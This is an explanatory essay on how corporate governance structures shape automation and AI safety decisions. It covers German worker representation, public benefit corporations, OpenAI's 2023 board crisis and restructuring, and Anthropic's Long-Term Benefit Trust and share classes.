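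A works council can't veto job cuts either. To dismiss 60 of its 100 reviewers, the insurer would have to negotiate with the council and pay compensation under a "social plan", which the conciliation committee can impose. Half a month's pay for each year of service is a common starting point. A reviewer who earns €5,000 a month and has worked there for ten years would receive €25,000, and compensating 60 such reviewers would cost €1.5 million. That would use up a few months of savings but wouldn't make the project unprofitable. Allianz's travel and assistance business planned up to 1,800 job cuts even though employee representatives hold half the seats on Allianz's supervisory board.

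### Whether worker representatives slow automation

Many economists expected worker directors to discourage investment. Once a company has bought a machine, it can't easily get the money back, so workers with power over the company could demand higher wages out of the machine's profits. Owners who foresee this "hold-up" would buy fewer machines.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tests this idea using a change in German law. Before August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the cut-off were otherwise similar, so comparing them could show the effect of worker directors.

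Age could still explain some of the differences, because older companies have had longer to grow. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If older companies paid 3% more than newer ones among both stock corporations and limited liability companies, the estimated effect of worker directors on wages would be zero.

They found no effect on wages or labour's share of income, but companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger. A Cato Institute brief on the research reports that these companies also had more capital per worker, with no evidence of lower revenue or employment. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* reports that shareholders' profits did not appear to suffer either.

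Capital per worker includes buildings and vehicles as well as robots, so it is only indirect evidence about automation, and the evidence predates generative AI. Still, we would expect less capital per worker if worker directors had been blocking machines. They held a third of the seats and could not have blocked much alone, so the result may not apply to companies where employees elect half the board.

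In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found in *Voice at Work* that this slightly raised productivity and capital per worker, and had at most small benefits for job quality. Managers and workers mainly used the new bodies to share information.

Studies of particular technologies have more mixed results. Belloc, Burdin and Landini examined more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and AI tools for analysing data, possibly because modern, well-run workplaces tend to have both. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found that German workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many jobs were physically demanding. Workers may welcome robots that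 spare them heavy lifting while resisting software that does office work such as reading insurance claims.

Worker representation therefore does not reliably reduce automation. It probably has more influence on how companies automate. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that robots did not raise existing manufacturing workers' risk of losing their jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Many of these workers moved to new occupations with the same employer, and the jobs that disappeared were ones that young people would have taken. German labour law may have contributed to this, although the researchers did not try to isolate the effect of worker representatives.

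Employee representatives also have no duty to speak for customers. At the insurer, they could accept the claims model in return for a promise of no dismissals. The reviewers would keep their jobs and shareholders would profit from the extra denials, but patients would still go without care.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. None of the three automatically comes first, whereas British directors consider wider interests as part of serving shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public, gives its benefit as developing and maintaining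 advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term.

If the insurer were a public benefit corporation, its directors could drop the model because it harmed patients, even though this would give up the $10 million saving. A shareholder who sued over the lost profit would probably lose. But the directors could also consider the patients and still keep the model. The law protects either decision if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve.

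Only shareholders, not patients or employees, can sue over how a board balances competing interests. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many funds could afford. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in 2025, when investors valued it at about $500 billion, making a 2% stake worth about $10 billion.

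Enforcement is weak mainly because the people who can sue are often the ones who gain when a company neglects its public benefit. A shareholder who sued to stop profitable denials would be paying legal fees for a result that lowers the value of their own shares. They would also have little information. Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

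Lemonade, a US insurer that listed its shares in 2020 as a public benefit corporation, uses automation extensively and promotes its use of AI to handle claims. In 2021 it posted on social media that its AI looked for signs of fraud in videos customers sent with their claims. In response to public criticism, the company deleted the posts and said that it did not let AI reject claims automatically. Its legal form may have made the criticism harder to dismiss.

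Companies can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped the status by May 2024. A Delaware company normally needs only its board's approval and a majority of shareholders' votes to do so.

### OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors could not elect or remove the directors, who had to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

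On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

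The directors had all the legal powers they needed, and no shareholder outvoted them. They lost because the staff could move to Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of an almost empty company. The board barely tried to explain its reasons, and a board that can't persuade employees that its reasons are good may be unable to use its powers.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is poor evidence about how such boards treat dangerous AI. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, managers decided what the board heard, as they do at many ordinary companies, even though this board had a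 legal duty to humanity.

### What the attorneys general required

A US charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to enforce this. OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

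The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out several conditions in return for not objecting:

1. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
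2. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
3. The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's own board, but may observe its meetings.
4. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to how it governs itself.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which would let directors weigh safety against returns. It would be hard to enforce, because an attorney general would have to find out that directors had let money influence a decision. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they largely supervised themselves. The conditions barely cover people who lose work to OpenAI's products. If an insurer uses one of OpenAI's models to deny care, the foundation's committee could regard that as the insurer's responsibility.

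A public listing may put pressure on the agreement. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation and the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company would not list in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that it would likely be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

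### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of its directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.

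The trust lost its majority in May, when one of its four appointees resigned, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors would have lost to management on any question that split the board this way.

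Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filing describes five classes of shares, which separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
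| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's share elects four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share. Any four founders voting together can therefore decide who fills the other three seats and whether any ordinary shareholder proposal passes. The founders own only around a tenth of the shares that carry a claim on profits.

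NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It can replace its four directors with people who will. But the founders also influence the choice of directors. Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of control from having an independent nominating committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. Two directors chosen by the trust sit on a separate safety and risk committee.

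It has long been unclear who can overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust, it described a safeguard that let sufficiently large shareholder majorities change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the company had not published the details. According to loops, the company's charter contained no such mechanism, which suggests it was in the unpublished trust agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the listing has protected the trust much better from outside investors than from the people it supervises.

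### Who decided to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and OpenAI also shelved a planned release. These are the sort of decisions a board with a duty to humanity ought to make. But when a company announces a pause in its own name, we can't tell whether directors ordered it, approved managers' plan or heard about it afterwards.

OpenAI's safety committee could have stopped the release, and Anthropic's trustees are said to see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before it comes out. The best evidence that the boards' control mattered would be a record of directors insisting on a pause that managers opposed. Without such a record, we shouldn't credit the pauses to the unusual boards, because managers had their own reasons to stop, including security incidents and the threat of regulation.

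Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. However, thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but expects the rest of the industry to join any broader slowdown.

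### For and against insulation from investors

Insulation from shareholders lets directors give up profit without losing their seats. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who bought the shares anyway can hardly claim that the company promised to put returns first. Insulation also protects the company from an activist fund that wants faster cost cuts. A board that faces election every year could find it much harder to delay a profitable model over a risk that might never materialise.

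But a company with an insulated board still needs money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the pace of its third quarter, when revenue was almost $17 billion. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic has more than enough cash to pay that, so it could afford a short pause. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers while it released no new models.

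Competition also limits what one such board can achieve. In the four-company market, an insulated board could keep its workers and accept being $6 million worse off, but its rivals would still automate. Insulation is more useful against a harm that one company can prevent alone, such as wrongful denials at the insurer.

The main objection to freeing a board from investors is that it may then answer to nobody. Shareholders are self-interested, but they can at least remove directors who are lazy or wrong. Founders who control the votes can ignore good advice as well as bad. The Straits Times notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of opposing shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. If outside investors had controlled Meta, they might have protected both the children and the company's money.

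Some insulated boards are supervised more than others. German worker directors have to win their colleagues' votes, and OpenAI's foundation has to deal with two attorneys general, elected officials who can sue. Anthropic's trustees face neither form of supervision. When the company set up the trust, it gave the right to enforce the trust's terms to itself and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders, who may prefer passive trustees. The trustees left one of their four board seats empty for at least four months while Anthropic prepared the largest share sale in history, and nobody outside the company could vote them out for it.
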